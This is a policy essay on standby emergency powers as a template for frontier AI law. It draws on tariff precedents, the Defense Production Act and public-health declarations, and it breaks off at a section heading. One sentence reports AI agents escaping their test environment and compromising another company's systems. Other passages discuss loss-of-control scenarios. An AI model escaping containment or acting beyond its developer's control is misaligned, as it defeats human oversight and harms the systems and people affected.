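# Standby emergency powers as a model for AI law

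## What a standby power is and why it is proposed for AI

A standby power is a legal authority that a legislature enacts in advance but that takes effect only when a condition stated in the law occurs. Well-known American examples include the Defense Production Act for military supply, public-health emergency declarations for epidemics, and the powers to wind down a failing financial company in a banking crisis.

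In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed similar powers over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, for instance, includes a "residual emergency authority" for an imminent threat that the safety standards in force don't adequately address. Such powers usually work through emergency orders, which are binding instructions to a named company to stop or restrict an activity.

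### Grant, trigger, limits and readiness

A working standby power has four parts. The grant states what an official may do, and to whom. The trigger is the condition that must exist before the official may act. The limits set how far the official may go, for how long and by what procedure. Readiness is the staff, information, supplies, money and practice needed to use the power as soon as someone activates it. A legislature can write the first three into a statute that looks complete without providing for readiness, which depends on budgets and hiring year after year.

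Two official acts connect the trigger to the grant. The first is a finding, which is a written determination that the facts the trigger requires exist. The second is activation, which is the declaration, proclamation or order that brings the power into effect.

Section 315 of the Tariff Act of 1922 illustrates every part of a standby power, though it did not concern emergencies. It let the president adjust import duties, and an importer challenged it in the U.S. Supreme Court case *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928).

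| Part | Section 315 of the Tariff Act of 1922 |
|---|---|
| Grant | The president may raise or lower a duty that Congress has set. |
| Trigger | An investigation shows that the duty does not equalize production costs in the United States and the principal competing country. |
| Limits | No change may exceed 50 percent of the statutory rate or move goods on or off the duty-free list. Interested parties get notice and a hearing. A change takes effect after thirty days, and the president must modify or end it when the cost difference changes or disappears. |
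| Readiness | A standing Tariff Commission investigates before any proclamation. |

In May 1924, President Calvin Coolidge used the section to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, the full 50 percent increase the law allowed. In his proclamation, he cited the Commission's investigation and hearing, named Germany as the principal competitor, and found that the existing duty did not equalize costs.

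AI proposals so far look weakest on the trigger and the readiness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a proposed federal framework, points to a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. The framework would require CAISI, the federal center that tests AI systems, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so in the institute's view the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

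### Three things a standby power resembles

Ordinary regulation applies all the time. California's SB-53 has imposed incident-reporting duties on frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. A company must comply with such rules whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas a standby power requires little of it until activation. The two approaches depend on each other. An official who has to make a finding about a dangerous model needs information, and routine reporting is one of the few ways to get it before a crisis. In turn, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reporting duty presumes a recipient who can trace, contain and repair the problem.

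A legislature can also wait and pass an emergency law after the event, when it knows what happened and can fit the remedy to the facts. But this delays the response, and the legislature will probably draft the limits in some haste. In 1794 Congress instead authorized President Washington in advance to lay an embargo on ships in American ports "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", but only for a prescribed period and only while Congress was not in session. Congress could decide for itself when it was sitting, so the power was justified only by the need to act when Congress could not, a narrower ground than general convenience.

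The if-then commitment is the idea most similar to a standby power. A company sets a threshold for some dangerous capability and promises particular safety, security or governance measures once a model crosses it. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. Mengesha and colleagues trace if-then commitments to a September 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Karnofsky had nation-states in mind, but it was AI developers who adopted the idea.

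Like a standby power, a voluntary commitment takes effect when a set condition is met, but it has no legal force. The company that made the promise can rewrite it, and commercial pressure gives it reasons to. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 (February 2026) makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals. They add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Developers themselves do not claim that promises are enough. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

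Turning an if-then commitment into a statute would solve the problem of enforcement, but an agency that relied on the same uncertain tests would still face the same disputes over whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### The constitutional basis in the United States

The Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, so a law that takes effect when the president declares it is open to the objection that Congress has given away its power to make law. The foundational answer to this objection is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1892 decision in *Field v. Clark*.

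The tariff act of October 1890 admitted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. Its third section directed the president to suspend free entry for any country whose own duties on American products he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The challengers called this a transfer of legislative power, but the Court disagreed because Congress itself had specified the goods, the circumstances, and the exact duties that would apply during a suspension. Once the president found the required fact, he had to act, and he could choose only how long the suspension lasted. The Court reasoned that Congress had legislated when it declared that the suspension would take effect "upon a named contingency", and that the president was its "mere agent" in ascertaining and declaring the event.

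The Court supported this reading with its earlier decision in the case of the brig *Aurora*, which accepted that a proclamation by President Madison about French trade edicts could revive an expired act of Congress. It also listed similar statutes going back to the embargo law of 1794, and borrowed a Pennsylvania court's practical argument that a legislature must be able to write laws about things "future and impossible to fully know". Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller agreed with the outcome but thought that the section did delegate legislative power.

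*Hampton* went further, because the 1922 act required the president to work out the new rate as well as declare that a condition existed. Chief Justice Taft wrote for the Court that Congress may let an executive officer decide when a law takes effect, if that depends on future conditions. He added that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" for the officer to follow. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a legal commentary, traces the modern doctrine to this decision but notes that the Court still formally relied on the older "contingency theory" of *Field*.

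The importer's lawyer in *Hampton* made an objection that applies with more force to AI. He argued that there is "no magic about the word 'finding'", because nobody can find a difference in production costs without judgment and choice at every stage. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the difference might be hard to fix exactly, but that what Congress was looking for was perfectly clear. The government's lawyers also argued that if officials could not ascertain the costs in some case, the statute would still be valid but would not operate in that case.

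A finding that a model is about to cause a catastrophe is a forecast that experts may dispute, whereas a finding about foreign duties starts from published rates. If the same official also chooses the remedy, the law's validity depends on the intelligible-principle test, because the reasoning in *Field* covers only an official who declares a fact and applies a consequence that Congress has already written. A drafter can make the law easier to defend by specifying in the statute what an emergency order may contain. The older precedents give some support for a loose trigger, since the 1794 law required only the president's opinion. But the U.S. Supreme Court applied them to trade with other nations, where it thought large presidential discretion was often desirable, and an order to a domestic company to stop training a model is a different matter. The government's second reply in *Hampton*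 also points to a practical problem, which is that a power can be valid but useless if nobody can prove that its trigger has been met.

### The argument from uncertain timing

The main reason to use standby powers for AI is that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. Two forecasts from 2026 differ widely on the timing.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, concerns a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

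The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

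Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the dates refer to different milestones, and a system could replace programmers long before it outperformed nearly everyone at everything. Even within the survey, the uncertainty is large. Again assuming that AGI arrives, experts put a 25 percent chance on it arriving by 2039 and a 75 percent chance on it arriving by 2065, so the middle half of the probability spans 26 years.

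Forecasts also change quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their dates had moved slightly earlier again by August. The survey panel also had trouble with near-term forecasts. It estimated how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The group medians ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

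A legislature that writes a start date into an AI law has to side with either supporters or opponents of regulation. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) describes a resulting stalemate in which supporters fear that the date will come too late, opponents fear that it will come too early, and supporters have no reason to trust a promise to regulate later. A law that stays dormant until an official makes a finding could resolve the dispute, because it puts that promise into statute.

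LawAI's example is a hypothetical export rule for models with risky capabilities. The rule would take effect after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the covered models with error rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. An emergency power would use the same legal mechanism, but its condition would be a danger rather than cheap compliance. LawAI concedes that nothing in the rule's text forces the Secretary to make the determination, so a hostile administration could put it off.

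A conditional law also gives the government time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that the government could restrain frontier development today with almost no preparation, but that preparing would make the restraint more effective and less costly. The same month, after agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

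The argument from timing does not remove the need to guess what kind of emergency will come. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. A trigger written around loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions and the developer cannot readily stop it, might be just as poorly suited to an emergency involving a stolen model or an engineered pathogen. Broader wording covers more cases but leaves more to the official's judgment, which brings back the objection from *Hampton*.

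### What can happen while nobody uses the power

If Congress enacted a standby power in late 2026 and the emergency arrived with AGI, the power would go unused for 13 to 39 years on the experts' middle range. If the emergency arrived with the Automated Coder instead, the wait would be less than two years on Kokotajlo's median. Drafters have to allow for both possibilities, and the longer wait raises two difficulties.

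An unused power may lose public consent. The officials who eventually activate it will not be the ones the legislature had in mind, and the companies they restrict may not exist yet. The public would have reason to be suspicious, because governments can abuse such authority. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that rules based on case-by-case risk assessments are easier for a malicious government to abuse than a limit on computing power that applies equally to every frontier company. Requiring the legislature to renew its consent at intervals is one remedy, but the power might then lapse before it is needed. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a law passed in 2026 would need at least one renewal to last until the experts' early date of 2039.

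An unused agency may also lose the ability to act, or never acquire it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes building that ability now while avoiding heavy regulation. As a first, rough measure of how much there is to build, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI crisis scenarios and judged that all but one would generally need preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could defeat the response. The ratings are the team's own, with at most two for each capability, and the team calls the numbers illustrative. The team's example of decay is better documented. In the mid-2000s the United States derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and those scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

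## The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, pay companies to expand production, and collect information from industry. Federal agencies use parts of it every working day, so it has largely escaped decay from disuse and fits the definition of a standby power only loosely. It is still a leading American precedent for giving orders to private companies on national-security grounds, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic.

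The original Act had seven titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including the one on wage and price controls. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the remaining three, and *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes them at greater length.

| Title | Grant | Trigger | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
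| Title I: priorities and allocations | Make companies accept government contracts and fill them first; allocate materials | The president deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | A stricter finding before the president controls the civilian market |
| Title III: productive capacity and supply | Loan guarantees, loans, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies | A written determination that conditions in the statute exist | Notice to Congress above $50 million and, for purchases and subsidies, an act of Congress; the president can waive both |
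| Title VII: general provisions | Demand information from companies; approve voluntary agreements between competitors; block certain corporate transactions | The president's discretion for information; a finding for voluntary agreements | Confidentiality for most of the information collected |

### A priority order from agency to factory

Suppose the Defense Department needs rocket motors for a missile. It doesn't have to ask the White House, because the president has already delegated the Title I power to cabinet departments through Executive Order 13603. A contracting officer writes the purchase order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the most frequently used set of Title I regulations, and adds a priority rating and a delivery date. The ordinary rating is DO, and a higher one, DX, is for a few of the most urgent programs.

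The manufacturer must generally accept the order and move it ahead of unrated work if needed to meet the delivery date. When it buys casings or propellant from other firms, it puts the same rating on its own purchase orders. The obligation thus passes down the supply chain to factories that may never have dealt with the government, and each firm's commercial customers wait longer. Violating Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is small compared with the value of most defense contracts.

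The Defense Department estimated that it placed about 300,000 rated orders a year, a figure widely reported early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It places these orders without an emergency declaration.

### Findings in place of emergencies

Title III authorizes spending, and it too requires a finding. Before the government buys goods or pays subsidies under section 303, the president must personally determine that the statute's conditions are met. In April 2026, for example, President Trump determined that capacity to transmit, process and store natural gas was essential to national defense.

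A declared emergency matters here mainly because it lets the president waive the determination itself and the requirement for an act of Congress. He can also waive them without an emergency, by determining that action is needed to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Presidents of both parties do this regularly. President Biden did so in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump did so in each of his April 2026 energy determinations. *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), from the law firm Akin, summarizes another such waiver, for oil production and refining.

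Title VII lets the government find out what industry can make. The president may demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to run the Act, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000. The government usually collects this information through industry surveys. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense, according to a Pentagon release carried by Newsroom America.

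The same title lets competitors plan together in ways antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Trump approved such voluntary agreements for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran. He found in a memo that fragile supply chains and bottlenecks might impair the country's ability to produce more missiles, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

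Title I has one stricter test, in section 101(b). It applies when the president wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, which goes well beyond moving one contract up the queue. The president must make two findings:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
- The government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly as to cause "appreciable hardship".

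Even this test does not require a declared emergency. It depends on the facts of the shortage, so a president could in principle use the power before a crisis becomes public, or long after the public has stopped seeing it as a crisis.

### How "national defense" widened

All of these powers depend on the definition of "national defense", which Congress has broadened several times. In 1994 it added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law. In 2003 it added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition now also covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. A bill before the current Congress would add housing.

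Presidents have widened the Act's use further through their findings. Administrations have used it for missile production, baby formula and clean energy, and since 2025 for minerals, oil and gas. In July 2025 the Defense Department used section 303, which does not mention equity investments, to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The purchase put the department in a position to become the company's largest shareholder.

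*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the result as "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties use to subsidize favored industries. The Act's past uses support much of this description. But Congress wrote energy and infrastructure into the Act's definition of "national defense", and it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal year 2027 alone.

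### COVID-19

The pandemic tested whether a law that the Pentagon used every day would work for other agencies. In one sense it did, because no one had to draft a new power first. The Trump and Biden administrations gave priority to vaccine-related contracts and paid companies to make medical supplies, and Congress added $11 billion in two relief laws. Some members of Congress nonetheless complained that Trump was slow to use the law.

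The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did much of the work. It bought and allocated scarce medical supplies under contract, and acted against hoarding and price gouging. FEMA later noted that it might have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the Act, and that this might have contributed to confusion among agencies. The experience of Pentagon contracting officers had not prepared FEMA to buy and ration masks.

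### The Sable pipeline order

In 2015 a pipeline near Refugio State Beach in California burst and caused one of the state's worst oil spills. The line then sat unused for more than a decade. Sable Offshore, a Houston company, bought the oil operation in 2024 and wanted to restart it. Under a 2020 federal consent decree, the California State Fire Marshal had to approve any restart, and in October 2025 he refused because Sable had not finished the required repairs. A state court had also forbidden a restart until the company complied with state and local rules.

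In early March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department published an opinion that the president could order Sable to begin production despite the injunction. On March 13, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the order under the Defense Production Act, citing an energy crisis that affected national security. Oil was flowing the next day, according to KEYT's *Judge upholds injunction despite forced restart of local oil production* (2026).

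The courts then disagreed about whether the order overrides state law. On April 17 a state judge, Donna Geck, kept the injunction in place and wrote that nothing permits a company under such an order "to violate other laws", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority in oil pipeline* (2026). On August 19 a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, held that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with running the pipeline. He moved enforcement of the safety rules from the Fire Marshal to a federal pipeline agency but left the rules in force. He also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating the consent decree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026).

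California had also argued that the administration lacked the facts to justify using the Act at all. Wilson rejected this argument too, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026). His ruling is one trial court's view, and lawyers expected an appeal. If the ruling stands, a broadly worded finding will be hard to challenge, and an order under the Act can displace a state's safety regulator.

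The case is directly relevant to AI law because California and New York have their own rules for frontier developers, and an emergency order to an AI company could easily conflict with them. Two judges read the Defense Production Act in opposite ways within about four months. A new statute could avoid that dispute by stating which state rules an order displaces. The analogy is limited because Wright ordered a company to start something, whereas the AI proposals mostly concern orders to stop.

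### The sunset clause

Most of the Act has always carried a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress had renewed it at least 53 times by early 2026, or roughly once every 17 months. Four sections never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on the review of foreign investments.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering all of the 1991 Gulf War, the kind of event the Act was meant for. The second began in October 2025, when a six-year extension ran out. Congress revived the Act in November, but only until January 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records. In December 2025, it extended the Act to September 30, 2026.

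The next extension was shorter still. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of a stopgap funding law, changes the expiry date to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The government continued to announce new Title III spending in October, which is consistent with the final law including the extension.

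The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but most of it will lapse after December 11 unless Congress extends it again. Government funding and several other programs expire the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension, into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes.

Regular renewal is supposed to make legislators reconsider a power. Some renewals have done so, and Congress often uses them to pass amendments. But the draft for September 2026 dealt with the Act in a single sentence that changed one date, between sections on food aid and chemical-safety fees. Congress can renew a power this way many times without examining how presidents have used it.

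### The proposal to require a declared emergency

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 7688, would combine a five-year renewal with a substantial revision. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with members of both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the existing findings in section 101(b) and adds a further condition. The president could control the civilian market only to address one of three things:

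- a national emergency that the president has declared
- a natural disaster that the president has declared under the Stafford Act
- a public-health emergency that the health secretary has determined

Control of a material would end after one year. The president could extend it by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that this was essential.

In June, Davidson offered the same wording as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Representative Gary Palmer filed a rival amendment with the committee that would only move the expiry date to 2031. The House passed its defense bill in July, but by late October the Senate had not managed to open debate on its own version, so the emergency condition was not law.

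The bill's wording suggests that the new condition would not restrict the Pentagon's rated orders, which could continue without any emergency. The condition sits in section 101(b), which applies only to control of the general distribution of a material. The Congressional Research Service instead reads the condition as covering all of Title I, which would also restrict ordinary priority orders. A smaller edit, deleting "or appropriate" from section 101(a), would affect priority orders more, because the president could use them only when he deems them necessary.

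The argument for the change is strongest for control of the civilian market, which is the most intrusive power. That control affects every buyer of a material, including people who have no dealings with the government. A declaration is a public act with a date and a stated reason, so Congress and the press would know the power was in use and could ask when it would end. The one-year cap would keep a temporary shortage from leading to permanent rationing. The change would have little effect on routine procurement.

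Opponents can reply that the condition would delay action when early action matters most. A president who sees a shortage coming might want to redirect supplies before the event that would justify a declaration, and the declaration itself could set off panic buying. The condition is also a weak check, because the president or a member of his cabinet makes all three declarations. It could even encourage presidents to declare more emergencies so they can use the power.

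It would also not apply to most of the uses critics complain about. The clean-energy subsidies, the MP Materials shares and the 2026 oil and gas funding all came under Title III. The Sable order required one company to run one pipeline, which probably does not count as controlling the general distribution of oil. Other parts of H.R. 7688 address these cases more directly. The bill would abolish the Title III waivers, keep government holdings below 15 percent of a company's shares, and bar payments to companies in which the president, the vice president, the officials who oversee the Act or their close relatives own at least a fifth of any class of shares. But it would also drop the rule that large section 303 projects need an act of Congress.

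The emergency condition seems worth having, though its effect would be modest. It would make the most drastic power more visible while barely disrupting daily work, but it would not affect most of the Act's expansion. If a president wanted to ration advanced chips across the civilian market in an AI crisis, he would normally have to declare a national emergency first, because a disaster or public-health declaration would rarely fit.

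### Practice and drift

A power in routine use is readier than a dormant one because contracting officers know the forms, manufacturers know what a rating means, and the regulations already exist. But only the people who use the power gain this experience. FEMA lacked trained staff in the pandemic even though the Pentagon had decades of practice. Even the Pentagon was slow with a less familiar part of the Act. The munitions agreements of June 2026 took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

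The Act's arrangements for coordinating agencies have fared worse. In 2009 Congress created an interagency Defense Production Act Committee to advise the president and required him to appoint an executive director. No president ever did, and Congress later removed the requirement and limited the committee's reporting duties to Title I. H.R. 7688 would revive the committee, require agencies to write annual strategies based on a tabletop exercise, and create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would cover AI, among other subjects. The exercise could let agencies that seldom use the Act practice using it without issuing orders to any company.

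Routine use of the Act is risky because each success makes it seem normal to use the Act for something further from its original purpose. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The administration said this would lower fuel prices, but experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were skeptical. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Each project has some connection to energy supply, which is part of the statutory definition of national defense, but lowering fuel prices for motorists is very different from arming troops in Korea.

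A legislature could try to give agencies practice with AI powers, without letting the use of those powers gradually expand, by separating the milder ones from the power to halt a model. Agencies could use the milder powers every year, such as surveys, information requests and joint exercises with developers. The power to halt a model would need its own narrow trigger, and routine use of the milder powers should not count as a precedent for it. The Defense Production Act draws a similar line in section 101(b), but much of its growth has come through Title III, where presidents can waive the main limits by their own determination.

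## Public-health emergency declarations

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act fits the definition of a standby power better than the Defense Production Act does, because most of its powers become available when one official, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), formally declares an emergency. Congress added the section in 1983. Secretaries declared 40 public health emergencies between August 2005 and November 2022, for storms and wildfires as well as diseases, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

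Officials used public-health emergency powers most heavily during COVID-19. Courts and state legislatures then cut back several kinds of health authority, which shows what can happen to emergency powers after extensive use.

### The finding and the 90-day term

The Secretary must determine either that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency or that such an emergency otherwise exists, for instance because of a bioterrorist attack. The Secretary first consults other health officials "as may be necessary", which leaves the choice of officials open. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, notes that no law defines a public health emergency or sets a severity threshold for one, so in practice the Secretary decides whether one exists. Unlike the 1922 tariff law, section 319 requires no investigation or hearing.

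A declaration lasts until the emergency ends or 90 days pass, unless the Secretary extends it, and the Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours, according to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a summary by the department's preparedness office (ASPR). Section 319 allows renewal "on the basis of the same or additional facts", so the Secretary does not have to show that anything has changed. It also gives Congress no special procedure for ending a declaration, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto.

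### What a declaration unlocks

A section 319 declaration mostly lets the department spend, hire and waive rules. Among other things, the Secretary can:

- make grants, sign contracts, and investigate the cause, treatment and prevention of the disease
- draw on a reserve fund, if it has any money in it
- let a state temporarily reassign health workers whose salaries the federal government pays, if the governor asks
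- extend deadlines for data and reports that federal law requires

The Secretary can use some powers before declaring an emergency. ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* describes a waiver of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally slows federal surveys. The Secretary can use the waiver for voluntary data collection once a disease is significantly likely to become an emergency. Waiving certain Medicare and Medicaid rules requires both a section 319 declaration and a presidential declaration of an emergency or disaster. In 2020, the Secretary declared the COVID-19 emergency on January 31, and the president's declarations followed six weeks later, on March 13.

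Two of the most important powers of the pandemic have their own triggers and do not depend on section 319.

| Power | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Section 319 declaration | A public health emergency exists | Opens the powers listed above |
| Emergency use authorization, under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | An emergency or threat exists, or there is significant potential for one; the HHS Secretary then declares that emergency use is justified | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow unapproved medicines, vaccines, tests and devices, one product at a time |
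| Declaration under the PREP Act of 2005 | A disease or other threat is a public health emergency, or there is a credible risk that it will become one | Protects companies and health workers from most lawsuits over the products the declaration covers, except for willful misconduct |

To issue an emergency use authorization, the FDA must conclude that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. This is a lower standard than full approval requires. The Department of Health and Human Services made the determination needed for COVID-19 authorizations in February 2020, and the FDA authorized the first vaccine that December.

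Because each emergency power has its own trigger, officials can end one and keep another. The section 319 declaration for COVID-19 expired in May 2023, but the FDA's emergency authorizations continued, and in December 2024 the department extended the liability protection to the end of 2029. The extension helps vaccine makers, who need to know their legal exposure years ahead. But the public heard that the emergency was over while some emergency law remained in force.

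All three powers mainly help companies, states and health workers to act, whereas emergency orders to AI developers would prohibit actions. The closest public-health parallels to such orders are therefore quarantines, mask mandates and closures. These measures rest mostly on state law and on a different section of the federal Act, and they attracted most of the backlash.

### Two runs of renewals

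Health secretaries in two administrations renewed the COVID-19 declaration 13 times, and other laws came to depend on it. In March 2020, Congress raised the federal share of Medicaid costs for as long as the declaration lasted, on condition that states did not drop people from the program. Ending the declaration would therefore have cost states money and allowed them to remove millions of people from Medicaid, regardless of how severe the pandemic was.

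Congress removed this obstacle in December 2022 by giving the Medicaid rule its own end date. A month later, the Biden administration announced that the declaration would end on May 11, 2023. The House was then about to vote on a bill to end it immediately. The bill passed the House but never became law.

The opioid declaration has lasted far longer and attracted much less attention. Acting Health Secretary Eric Hargan made it on October 26, 2017. In March 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy (2026) renewed it for another 90 days, which was about the 34th renewal if the earlier ones also lasted 90 days each. His one-sentence determination cites "the continued consequences of the opioid crisis" and gives no figures.

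Fentanyl deaths were falling when Kennedy extended the declaration a year earlier, as the headline of New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025) notes. The National Association of Counties reported in *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis* that overdose deaths had fallen 25.5 percent over the previous year, but that about 150 Americans were still dying of overdoses every day. That is an emergency in the ordinary sense of the word, but a chronic one, and Congress has had more than eight years to write permanent law for it.

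The department has used the opioid declaration modestly. According to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS*, the declaration has helped the department collect information and speed up treatment demonstrations and research support. Few people have a reason to object to these uses, so nobody presses the Secretary to stop. The COVID-19 declaration, by contrast, had determined opponents in Congress.

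The 90-day limit didn't force either declaration to end. The official who held the power also decided whether to keep it, and renewal required only a signature and a notice to Congress four times a year. Britain's Coronavirus Act required ministers to return to Parliament every six months. Easy renewal helps in a long epidemic because the powers don't lapse when legislators are deadlocked, as most of the Defense Production Act did in October 2025. The opioid powers also do little harm, whereas a renewable order to stop training a model would add to the company's losses with every term. A statute could require new evidence or a vote to renew such an order. It should also keep unrelated benefits from depending on the declaration, since the Medicaid rule gave states a reason to want the emergency to continue.

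### Authority without money

Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983 so that the Secretary could respond quickly to immediate needs in an emergency, and put money into it in 1987 and 1993. The department last used the fund for the 1993 outbreak of hantavirus, a severe lung disease that rodents spread. By June 2023, the balance was about $57,000. Current and former officials told GAO that this was too little to be useful. The legal authority to spend the fund remained in force for those 30 years.

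During the 2016 Zika outbreak, officials redirected some Ebola funds to Zika vaccines and to protecting the blood supply, but first had to take time to check that the original appropriation allowed it. They found no federal money for leaflets aimed at pregnant women in Puerto Rico and eventually relied on private donations. Asking Congress for extra money can take two to three months, and the staff who write the request are often also running the response.

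In 2018 Congress created a second fund, for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and this time it kept adding money.

| | Public Health Emergency Fund | Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1983 | 2018 |
| Covers | Any public health emergency | Infectious diseases only |
| Money from Congress | In 1987 and 1993 | $800 million from fiscal year 2019 to May 2023 |
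| Uses | Last used for hantavirus in 1993 | COVID-19, Ebola and mpox |
| Balance in mid-2023 | About $57,000 | $560.5 million |

The newer fund is also available before a declaration, once the Secretary determines that an infectious disease has significant potential to imminently become an emergency. The Secretary made that determination for COVID-19 on January 22, 2020, nine days before declaring the emergency, and the CDC spent some of the money on airport screening and laboratory tests. For mpox, the money was available almost seven weeks before the declaration. The older fund's statute also allows spending on a potential emergency, but that fund was empty.

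The 2018 fund does not cover hurricanes or radiological accidents, and it received $600 million of its $800 million only after COVID-19 had begun. Members of Congress have proposed more general solutions. One bill would have put $5 billion into the older fund, and another would have provided appropriations whenever a Secretary declared certain kinds of emergency. Neither became law. An automatic appropriation would make an emergency power more usable, but it would also give officials a financial reason to declare an emergency. Even with the money, officials could not immediately hire trained staff or buy masks that the national stockpile lacks.

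### The eviction moratorium

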